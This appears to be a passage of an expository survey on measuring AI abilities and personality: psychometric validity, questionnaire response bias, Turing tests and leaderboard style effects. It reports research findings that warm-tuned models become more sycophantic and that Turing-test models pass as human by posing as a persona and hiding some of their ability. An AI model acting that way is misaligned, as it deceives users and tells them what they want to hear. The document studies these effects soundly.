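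The program also learns directly from the demand ratings and the model's past results, without using the ability scores. In a separate analysis, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed formula to predict success from the gaps between a model's abilities and an item's demands. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757, apparently on the same battery they used to estimate the abilities. The named abilities therefore predict success reasonably well, but not as well as a reader might expect from the headline figures.

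A stronger test would change one demand at a time. For example, researchers could add irrelevant paragraphs to a set of logic problems, which would make the relevant details harder to find without changing the logic. If the scales measure the abilities they are named after, models with low attention scores should lose the most accuracy. This test would come closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues require. Zhou and colleagues describe comparing abilities with demands as causal explanation, but they use the DeepSeek model's ability profile, not an experiment, to predict how its GSM8K score would change if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3 or 1.

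### Measurement layouts

In *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (2023), John Burden and colleagues model how a system's abilities and a task's demands combine to produce success or failure. They call this model a measurement layout. According to Zhou and colleagues, the method uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable level of each ability from the test results, then predicts the chance of success on a new task from those levels.

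As a simplified example, suppose an agent has to walk round a wall to reach a hidden reward, which requires both memory and navigation. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it has both abilities and 10 per cent otherwise. Before any tests, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of having each ability, independently of the other. It fails this task, then succeeds when the wall is transparent and it needs only navigation.

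| | Has navigation | Has memory | Success next time the reward is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| After failing with the hidden reward | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| After also succeeding with the transparent wall | 83% | 17% | 17% |

The failure alone could mean that either ability is missing, but the success makes memory the likely problem. In Zhou and colleagues' method, by contrast, failing an item with equally high demands for logic and chemistry lowers both scores. They acknowledge that their ability estimates therefore depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery.

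A layout's designer has to decide how the abilities combine, and can get this wrong. For example, the calculation above would be wrong if the agent could make up for poor memory by searching everywhere. Zhou and colleagues also object that experts have to build such models and rate the items by hand, which makes the method hard to use on thousands of items. A layout is probably better suited to a small set of well-controlled tasks, such as the animal tests described earlier.

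### Matching abilities to jobs

An employer may prefer a system whose failures are predictable to one with a higher average score. Suppose one system gets 90 per cent of a company's invoices right and makes its mistakes at random, while another gets 80 per cent right but fails only on handwritten ones. The company can give the handwritten invoices to a person and trust the second system with the rest, but if it uses the first system, someone has to check every invoice.

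Prunty and colleagues tried to identify in advance which work is suitable for AI systems. They rated existing benchmark items for 18 abilities they chose, including kinds of memory, planning and control, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They used the results to profile six AI systems, after checking on simulated agents that their method could recover known abilities. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each ability was to their work. They argue that workers know what their own jobs require, even if they can't predict what an AI system will do.

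The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, and the workplace activities relied on much the same core abilities. If most jobs need similar abilities, the importance ratings will usually rank the AI systems similarly for every job, so the ratings may not help much in choosing between systems.

A bigger limitation is that the weights show how important each ability is to a job, but not the minimum level the job requires. Suppose a job gives weights of 0.5 to memory, 0.3 to social skills and 0.2 to spatial reasoning. A system with levels of 4, 4 and 1 would have a weighted average of 3.4, and a system with level 3 in all three would have 3.0. But if the job needs level 2 in spatial reasoning, only the second system can do it. Rating the demands of actual work tasks would avoid this problem, but Prunty and colleagues consider it impractical for most jobs.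 They present their scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial, not as a replacement for one.

### What makes MMLU questions hard?

If we could tell from a question's wording how hard it was, we could predict success on new questions without trying them out first. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested this idea on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. They used the two-parameter formula to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, then tried to predict that difficulty from nine features of the text, such as rare words, sentence structure and the length of the chain of logical steps.

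The nine features explained only 3.57 per cent of the variation in difficulty. A small language model given the full question and answer options explained 12.7 per cent on questions it had not seen, and the subject alone explained 13.5 per cent. Paquin and Jain conclude that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text. That goes too far, because a larger model or rubrics like Zhou and colleagues' might do better. But the results do suggest that predicting which questions a model will get right is much harder within one benchmark than across 20 very different ones.

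The difficulty estimates were very consistent. When Paquin and Jain split the models into two random groups of 500, the estimates from the two groups correlated at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of original model family and size, so each group contained models closely related to those in the other. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for a new kind of model.

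Paquin and Jain also claim that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, and that its science and mathematics questions measure an ability "fundamentally separable" from what the other questions measure. Their evidence for the separation is fairly weak, since the two abilities correlated at 0.965. In the previous section's table, that correlation corresponds to a typical prediction error of about 5 points, compared with 20 for unrelated tests. The text features are also weak support for the claim about recall, because they explain so little of the difficulty.

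Small differences can still matter when someone is choosing between the best models. Paquin and Jain found that picking the top 50 by total score would miss 11 of the top 50 for science and mathematics. Some would be missed by chance even if both halves of the test measured the same ability, because the best models have similar scores. But a physics department choosing a model can easily look at the science score instead of the total.

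## Do personality questionnaires measure anything stable in a language model?

Two models can have the same science score even if one gives in whenever a user objects and the other keeps to its answer. A personality trait is a tendency of this kind that recurs in an individual's behaviour across situations and distinguishes that individual from others. Traits describe what someone usually does, unlike abilities, which are what they can do when they try.

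Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). They usually measure these by self-report, in which people rate statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Good questionnaires also include reversed statements, such as "I keep my cool". The tester subtracts those answers from 6 so that a high score always means more of the trait.

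To give such a questionnaire to a language model, researchers put a statement and the scale into a prompt and ask for a number. Some start a new conversation for each statement, while others use one conversation for the whole questionnaire, so earlier answers can affect later ones. Researchers may compare many models, run one model many times, or give one model many personas. They use these designs to answer different questions, which explains some of the disagreement about the results.

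### Traits on request

The best-known favourable study is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The models repeatedly answered two personality questionnaires of different lengths and theoretical backgrounds, along with 11 tests of related attributes.

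This design let Serapio-García and colleagues check both reliability and convergent validity. They concluded that the questionnaires could give reliable and valid measurements in language models, and that prompts could shape the traits a model presented, including in other text it wrote.

*MindShift* (2025) reports a similar result for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that clinicians use. The researchers prompted models with descriptions meant to raise or lower particular scores. With strong descriptions, scores in large fine-tuned Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models moved in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time when the aim was to raise them, and 95 to 97 per cent when it was to lower them. The MMPI's own check for inconsistent answers also worked, in that models that answered very inconsistently gave untrustworthy results.

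*MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid way to assess personality traits in language models, which goes too far. An actor who answers as an anxious character will get a high anxiety score, but this only shows that he knows how anxious people answer. On Borsboom and colleagues' causal account, these scores measure the description in the prompt, because the description is what made them vary. Serapio-García and colleagues aim to test how well models can emulate human traits, which is more modest and easier to defend. This leaves open whether a model has traits when the prompt doesn't describe any.

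### Agreeing with opposite statements

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models' answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The models often agreed both with statements describing them as extraverted and with statements describing them as introverted.

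Sühr and colleagues measured the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. They reverse-scored the reversed statements, then subtracted their average score from the average for ordinary statements. The difference should be about 0, as it was for people on average, and would be 4 for someone who strongly agreed with everything. It was 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference of 0.6 was higher than 89 per cent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

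Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended this to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. If $F$ is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary statements and $R$ the average answer to the reversed ones before correction, then

$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

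The bias is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. With one statement of each kind, four imaginary respondents might answer as follows:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model that tends to disagree | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

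The two people differ in neuroticism, while the two models differ only in bias. $F$ and $R$ are therefore negatively correlated among people like these and positively correlated among models like these. Meyer and colleagues found this contrast across the Big Five, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every statement, but the models' correlations stayed positive when these five were excluded.

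A questionnaire containing only statements about worrying would give the two models in the table scores of 4 and 2, so one would look anxious and the other calm. The questionnaire would also look highly reliable, because the first model would agree with every statement and the second would disagree with every one. Meyer and colleagues checked this with 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. They could predict how reliable each scale or task appeared almost entirely from its share of items on which trait and bias favour opposite answers. They also found that a tester could manufacture a profile for a model by selecting items.

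Choice tasks can have the same problem. A model that always picks option B will appear risk-seeking if B is always the risky option. In CogBattery's betting task, many models tended to choose a particular letter regardless of the stake it stood for.

Among the 46 open models, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly. The ten closed models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. The problem may be smaller in the leading models, though ten models are too few to be sure.

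These percentages describe differences between models. If fine-tuning had given all the models nearly the same traits, even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. The results are therefore a strong reason not to rank models by their questionnaire scores, but they don't rule out consistent tendencies in individual models.

Sühr and colleagues also examined whether answers to a 60-item questionnaire group into the Big Five, as they do in people. They had each model complete it 100 times with personas such as "I love to hike", and repeated this with other set-ups. No model's answers formed the five groups, so the test lacked measurement invariance. But a love of hiking is weak evidence of how anxious or organised someone is. If the personas hardly differed in the five traits, the five groups could not have appeared even in a model that could portray each trait well.

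### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Plisiecki and colleagues, reports that one component accounts for 47.1 per cent of the variation between 50 language models across 45 questionnaires. The next component accounts for only 12.0 per cent. Scores on 32 of the questionnaires had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the first component. Scores on a questionnaire about empathy and one about the need for clear answers both depend heavily on this component, although the two should measure quite different things.

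They interpret the component partly as willingness to claim experience. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other about some statements, including those about mental images, inner speech and empathy. This makes sense if the models differ in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves but know roughly what people would say. A score that gave most weight to such statements correlated 0.864 with the component. Some correlation was likely anyway, because the component is by definition what many of the answers have in common.

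Three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis then rated the statements for six properties, such as how much they concern someone's inner life and how socially desirable it is to agree with them. Plisiecki and colleagues used these ratings to predict how strongly agreement with each of 289 statements was associated with the component. Inner-life content had a weight of 0.233, and social desirability had a weight of −0.406. Models at one end of the component therefore more readily claim experiences and admit to unflattering things, while models at the other end deny experiences and give answers that make them look good.

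The six properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between statements, so this interpretation is partial. A general tendency to agree could also contribute, since Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the statements according to the models' own answers instead of using the standard scoring. Scores on the component also don't group by company. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on a scale that reached 8.05. None of this shows that any model has experiences, because a company could train a model to claim or deny them.

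### Self-reports and behaviour

Even a badly understood score would be useful if it predicted what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. The models also did tasks of four kinds:

- **Risk-taking:** choosing how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties.
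- **Honesty:** answering factual questions and stating confidence in each answer, then stating it again on review.
- **Sycophancy:** answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user has expressed the opposite opinion.
- **Stereotyping:** matching, for example, Black and White names with words such as "good" and "bad".

Han and colleagues compared six models before and after fine-tuning and found that the fine-tuned versions gave more consistent self-reports on five of the six traits. Fine-tuned models with higher conscientiousness scores also reported more self-regulation, as people do. But only about 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour on tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those had the direction expected from research on people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

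The study's design may explain part of this. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times with different settings and prompts, and tested whether runs with higher trait scores also differed in behaviour. Differences between runs of one model may be mostly noise, as with the 100 questionnaires from GPT-4 described earlier.

Their persona experiment avoids that problem because it changes the trait deliberately. They told models to be agreeable, then tested which measures predicted whether the persona was in use. In the main result, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the persona being in use by about 52 (coefficient 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). Similarly, a persona with strong self-regulation changed the self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

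Personas may have some effect on behaviour. Han and colleagues tested three wordings of the agreeable persona, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, with at least one significant result. Agreeableness also includes kindness and cooperation, so a model could become more polite without changing its answer to a moral dilemma. The experiment does show that self-reported agreeableness can change greatly while a behaviour that people might expect it to predict barely changes.

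#### Asking about a specific intention

Broad traits don't predict particular actions very well in people either; correlations rarely exceed 0.20 to 0.30. Most of the same team therefore tried narrower items in a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026). They based these on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intention to take a specific action predicts whether they will take it. One item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

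The study tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. Each model answered the questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The correlations below compare different runs of the same model and are averaged over the models.

| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
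| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average correlation within one conversation was 0.25, but it rose to 0.40 without the stereotyping task, a value similar to the correlation between intentions and actions in people. Even the most strongly correlated Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the other three tasks, so the questions in the first study were probably too broad.

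The results for separate conversations suggest that some of this success arose because the questions worked partly as instructions. Each questionnaire described a policy, such as playing carefully, and models tended to adopt a policy after being asked about it. When the questions were no longer in the model's context, its sycophantic behaviour changed and the correlation disappeared, although its self-reports stayed fairly similar.

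Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Three of the nine models without a clearly positive correlation had shown little or none even within one conversation. Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine.

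The stereotyping result is stable, but a model produced more stereotyped associations in runs where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Even so, anyone who took the self-report at face value would choose the wrong model settings.

### Traits measured from behaviour

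If self-reports are the problem, researchers could look for traits in what models do instead. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents working on tasks such as programming, research and customer service. They analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models in 50 harnesses.

A language model labelled each step as planning, reasoning, carrying out an action and so on, and a standard program counted kinds of words. This gave 318 features. After adjusting for the task and harness, Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if it met three conditions, which come close to the definition of a trait:

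1. Two random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task gave similar results (a reliability of at least 0.7).
2. Differences between models carried over from one kind of task to another (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
3. At least 10 per cent of the remaining variation was between models, not between runs of the same model.

The 79 features that passed formed six factors. Two describe how agents act. Planful agents say what they will do next at almost every step, and deliberate ones analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four describe how agents write, but are named after broader traits than they measure. A model counts as "responsible" if it often uses words such as "we", "you" and "please", and as "energetic" if it makes many remarks like "let me check". When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one kind of task at a time, the two factors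 for actions were almost unchanged each time.

These factors correlated only weakly with the models' Big Five scores. Energetic agents did not report noticeably more extraversion (r = 0.07), and planful ones did not report noticeably more conscientiousness (r = 0.12). But the reported significance levels imply only about 65 models per comparison, so the true correlation for extraversion could plausibly be between about −0.18 and 0.31. The upper end is about as high as the 0.30 that Zhao and colleagues give for people. Given what Meyer and colleagues found about response bias, the weak correlations may also be due more to the questionnaires than to the behavioural measures.

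The behavioural measures also have problems. A person who labelled 56 of the same steps agreed only modestly with the labelling model, with a score of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 22 of these steps as planning, and the person labelled 11. If the labelling model mistakes a phrase like "now I'll" for a plan, models that often use the phrase will consistently appear to plan more, and good reliability won't reveal the mistake.

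The list of results also includes Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with its release date and once without. These are probably the same model, so comparing them is an unplanned test of reliability. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, which is tolerable for rough comparisons. They differ by 3.0 on the sixth, "absolutist", which reflects words such as "never" and "always". Zhao and colleagues also found this factor the least stable.

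Planfulness was the only factor that correlated with greater success at the tasks (r = 0.38), which would account for about 14 per cent of the variation in success. Newer models were also more planful (r = 0.42) and have improved in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model state more plans would help it.

### Using a personality score

A questionnaire can show whether a persona prompt has changed how a model describes itself. A company that has written a cheerful character for a game could use one to check this, provided about half of the statements are reversed. It would still need to read the character's dialogue to see whether the character is cheerful with players. Researchers can also use questionnaires to study how training affects self-description. Han and colleagues found that fine-tuned models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

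Using a model's self-reports to predict its behaviour requires a specific question and a check of the prediction in a separate conversation, with the same model and task. The check involves measuring the behaviour, so self-reports save work only if they also predict behaviour in cases nobody has measured. A Big Five score from a model's default answers is not a sound basis for ranking models or deciding that one is safe to use.

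Someone who wants to know about a particular behaviour should usually test it directly. If a school worries that a tutoring model will give in to pupils, it can have testers insist on wrong answers in several subjects and count how often the model agrees. The testers should also object to some of the model's answers that are wrong, because a model that never changes its answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

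## Does an impression of personality show cognitive sophistication?

People usually judge a chatbot's personality by talking to it rather than by giving it a questionnaire. After half an hour of teasing, questions about their family and graceful apologies for mistakes, they may feel they have got to know someone. Some then conclude that a system with a distinct, warm or witty character must have a sophisticated mind that is also good at reasoning, planning and keeping track of what it has said.

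An impression of personality is evidence of cognitive sophistication only if sophisticated systems give that impression more often than unsophisticated ones do. We can check whether they do, because researchers can change a model's apparent personality without changing the model, and psychologists have measured both personality and ability in people and animals.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to see human qualities in a simple program, named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. Much of the effect comes from the reader. When ELIZA's output is "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?", the question seems perceptive because the reader has a father and many thoughts about him.

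Fluent writing encourages the same mistake. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites a line by the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, that what is dimly said is dimly thought. Readers of ChatGPT tend to reverse this and assume that clear writing comes from clear thinking. That doesn't follow from Tegnér's line, though it may still be true. The assumption did little harm when only people could hold a conversation, because anyone able to converse also had memory, plans and common sense. We can't assume that a language model has these too, because it is trained directly to produce plausible text.

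### Three-party Turing tests

Turing's imitation game, proposed in 1950, now provides some of the best data on how impressions of personality form. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge messaged a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median game had only eight messages.

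All the language models received a prompt telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also described the game and some recent news. In some games, the prompt added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Persona in the prompt? | Undergraduates chose it as human | Online workers chose it as human | Overall |
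|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person, so Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges did not choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. This criterion makes a small study easier to pass. GPT-4.5 without the persona was not significantly below 50 per cent among the online workers, but they played only 76 games against it, and its 42 per cent could easily be a real shortfall. ELIZA's low score does show that judges were not just guessing. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on the criterion, because judges chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

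Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Llama had got 65 per cent from online workers in the short games, but chance could explain the drop. The longer study had no condition without the persona, so it doesn't show how much the persona contributed to GPT-5's result.

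#### What the judges went by

The judges mostly made conversation. In 61 per cent of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

The judges gave similar reasons. The most common were about the witness's language (27 per cent), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as repeatedly avoiding questions. Some judges said only that they could tell. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them.

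Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness as human because it didn't know something or had made a mistake. Knowing too much could therefore reveal that a witness was a machine, so a model has to hide some of what it can do to win. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is, and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

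Many judges chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, so its votes are weaker evidence of charm than they first appear. One judge thought it was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. An earlier preprint, *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness (2024)*, found something like the opposite. It tested GPT agents prompted to be agreeable, neutral or disagreeable, and judges most often took the agreeable one for a person, 63.7 per cent of the time. Rudeness and kindness can both seem human, depending on what the judge expects of a machine, and those expectations will change as people get used to newer chatbots.

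### The same model with and without a character

Adding a few sentences to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's share of votes from 36 to 73 per cent. The model was the same in both conditions, so the change in the judges' impression can't have reflected a change in ability.

The opposite comparison counts just as strongly against treating an impression of personality as a sign of cognitive sophistication. Judges chose GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally often, although GPT-4o can translate, write programs and answer questions on most school subjects, and ELIZA can do none of these things. A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a judge's choice provides in each case.

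| What we want to know | Chance of being chosen in each case | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Was GPT-4.5 playing a character or not? | 73% and 36% | 2.0 |
| Is this GPT-4o or ELIZA? | 21% and 23% | 0.9 |
| Is this GPT-4.5 with a character or ELIZA? | 73% and 23% | 3.2 |

Learning that a judge took GPT-4.5 for a person doubles the odds that it had been given a persona. The same verdict on a system that is either GPT-4o or ELIZA is almost no evidence of which one it is. The last row shows that the impression still has some value, because a system that plays a part convincingly has at least the ability to follow a persona prompt, which ELIZA lacks.

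Jones and Bergen argue that the models could not have won by superficial tricks alone, because each game compared a machine directly with a person, and a model had to seem more human than half of the real people it met. This is partly right, since a witness that typed slang but never answered a question would have lost. But they also say that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and slang and occasional typing errors may be a large part of that fit in eight messages of small talk. The human witnesses had no persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

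The study has gaps as a test of whether an impression of personality shows ability. The judges said which witness was human, but they did not rate either witness's intelligence or describe its character, so we have to assume that seeming human is close to seeming to have a personality and a mind. Jones and Bergen also did not give GPT-4.5 a reasoning test with and without the persona. A persona could well lower the model's score, since a character who knows little chemistry ought to get chemistry questions wrong. This would change the model's performance but not its ability, and the score would recover with the old prompt. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had worked best of five prompts in a trial. Another might have made less difference, but one effective persona is enough to show that the impression can change while the model stays the same.

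### Style and judgements of quality

Votes on public leaderboards come closer to a judgement of ability, because voters say which answer is better. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. In August 2024 its operators added the style of each answer to the calculation:

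$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $s$ describes the style of its answer (length, headings, lists and bold type), and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward that style. Longer answers clearly won more votes. If voters cared only about content, and style were unrelated to it, $\gamma$ would be about zero. After adjustment for style, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

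This adjustment can remove too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful information. It can also remove too little, because the first version ignored tone. Tone mattered in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and took second place. The publicly released version later ranked about 32nd. Because the two versions were different models, the comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-4.5, but tuning for conversation is unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning enough to explain a gap of about thirty places.

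Confident wording also misleads people who are checking facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that were more or less assertive, and raters underestimated how many factual errors the assertive answers contained. A reader who takes confidence for competence will therefore tend to overrate a model with a confident character, and will find it harder to notice the errors that should correct that impression.

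### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth is one of the main things people judge in each other, because it suggests whether someone means to help or harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) cite research suggesting that people judge AI systems in the same way, and test how training a model to be warmer affects its accuracy.

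Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. People rated the new versions as warmer than the originals. The researchers then tested both versions on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions made more errors on all four topics, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine.

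The gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| The user states a wrong answer and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are higher than most of these averages, so they presumably come from particular models and conditions.

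Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever its purpose, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers explained little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Prompting a model to be warm had a similar effect, but it was smaller and less consistent. The cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways, but the control makes it likely that something about the warm style caused the errors.

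The warm models' scores on MMLU and on GSM8K's mathematics problems hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so the models had not become less able in general. They probably still had most of the knowledge they needed but used it less reliably in conversation, especially when a correct answer would have contradicted the user. Anyone who had checked only the standard scores would have missed this. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the warm models were cleverer, but anyone who thought so would have been trusting the less accurate version.

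It is less certain that these results apply to commercial chatbots, because companies may train their models more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will have the same drawback. A company could, for example, train a model on conversations in which a skilled therapist disagrees kindly.

### Personality and ability in people

The inference might still be a reasonable guess if warm or lively people tended to be more able. Stanek and Ones's *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023) summarises 60,690 relations between personality traits and cognitive abilities, drawn from a century of research on millions of people.

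Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, list each trait's correlation with general mental ability, corrected for the unreliability of the tests. A correlation $r$ is easier to picture if we choose two people at random and ask how often the one with more of the trait also has more of the ability. If both follow a bell curve, the chance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

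| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Chance that the person higher on the trait is also more able |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas (part of openness) | 0.40 | 63% |
| Industriousness (part of conscientiousness) | 0.32 | 60% |
| Openness | 0.26 | 58% |
| Sociability (part of extraversion) | 0.10 | 53% |
| Warmth | 0.01 | 50% |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 50% |
| Extraversion | −0.02 | 49% |
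| Neuroticism | −0.08 | 47% |

Warmth predicts cognitive ability no better than chance. Openness is a better predictor, and *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* summarises other research that found similar correlations, of 0.25 to 0.33. But openness accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in ability (0.26²), and an impression from a short chat would measure openness much less accurately than the tests in these studies did.

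Compassion, a part of agreeableness, has a correlation of 0.26 with cognitive ability in people, but this is weak evidence that a chatbot that seems kind is also clever. The figure comes from only 17 results covering 357,568 people, so a few very large samples may dominate it, and compassion's correlation with fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) is −0.07. The table doesn't include wit. Wit may well correlate with ability in people, since a good joke often depends on noticing an unexpected connection, but a model can also repeat a joke it has read.

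These correlations might not apply to language models anyway. A person's character and abilities develop together over many years, whereas a developer can change a model's character in an afternoon. Polite or lively wording was not associated with greater success among the agents that Zhao and colleagues analysed.

### Personality and ability in animals

Fluent language influences people who observe chatbots, a problem that research on animals avoids. *Factors Influencing Individual Variation in Farm Animal Cognition* defines personality in animals much as psychologists define it in people. Biologists usually study exploration, boldness, activity, aggression and sociability.

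Dougherty and Guillette (2018), in *Linking personality and cognition*, combined studies that compared personality traits such as boldness with how fast animals learned and how many mistakes they made. They found a link, but its direction varied. According to *Stressfulness of the design influences consistency of cognitive measures*, a study of wild mice, the average effect was close to zero. If boldness correlates 0.3 with learning speed in one species and −0.3 in another, the average is zero even though the two are related in both species. Without knowing the species, we could not then use an animal's boldness to predict whether it learns quickly.

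Individual studies suggest why the direction varies. Bold, exploratory animals often learn quickly in a new situation but adapt less well when the rules change, so the same animal may look clever on one test and slow on another. *The relationship between learning speed and personality is age- and task-dependent* (Zidar, Balogh et al., 2018) found that in red junglefowl, the ancestors of domestic chickens, the link depended on the bird's age as well as the task. The mouse researchers ran low-stress and high-stress versions of the same tests and found that stress changed the correlations between personality and cognition.

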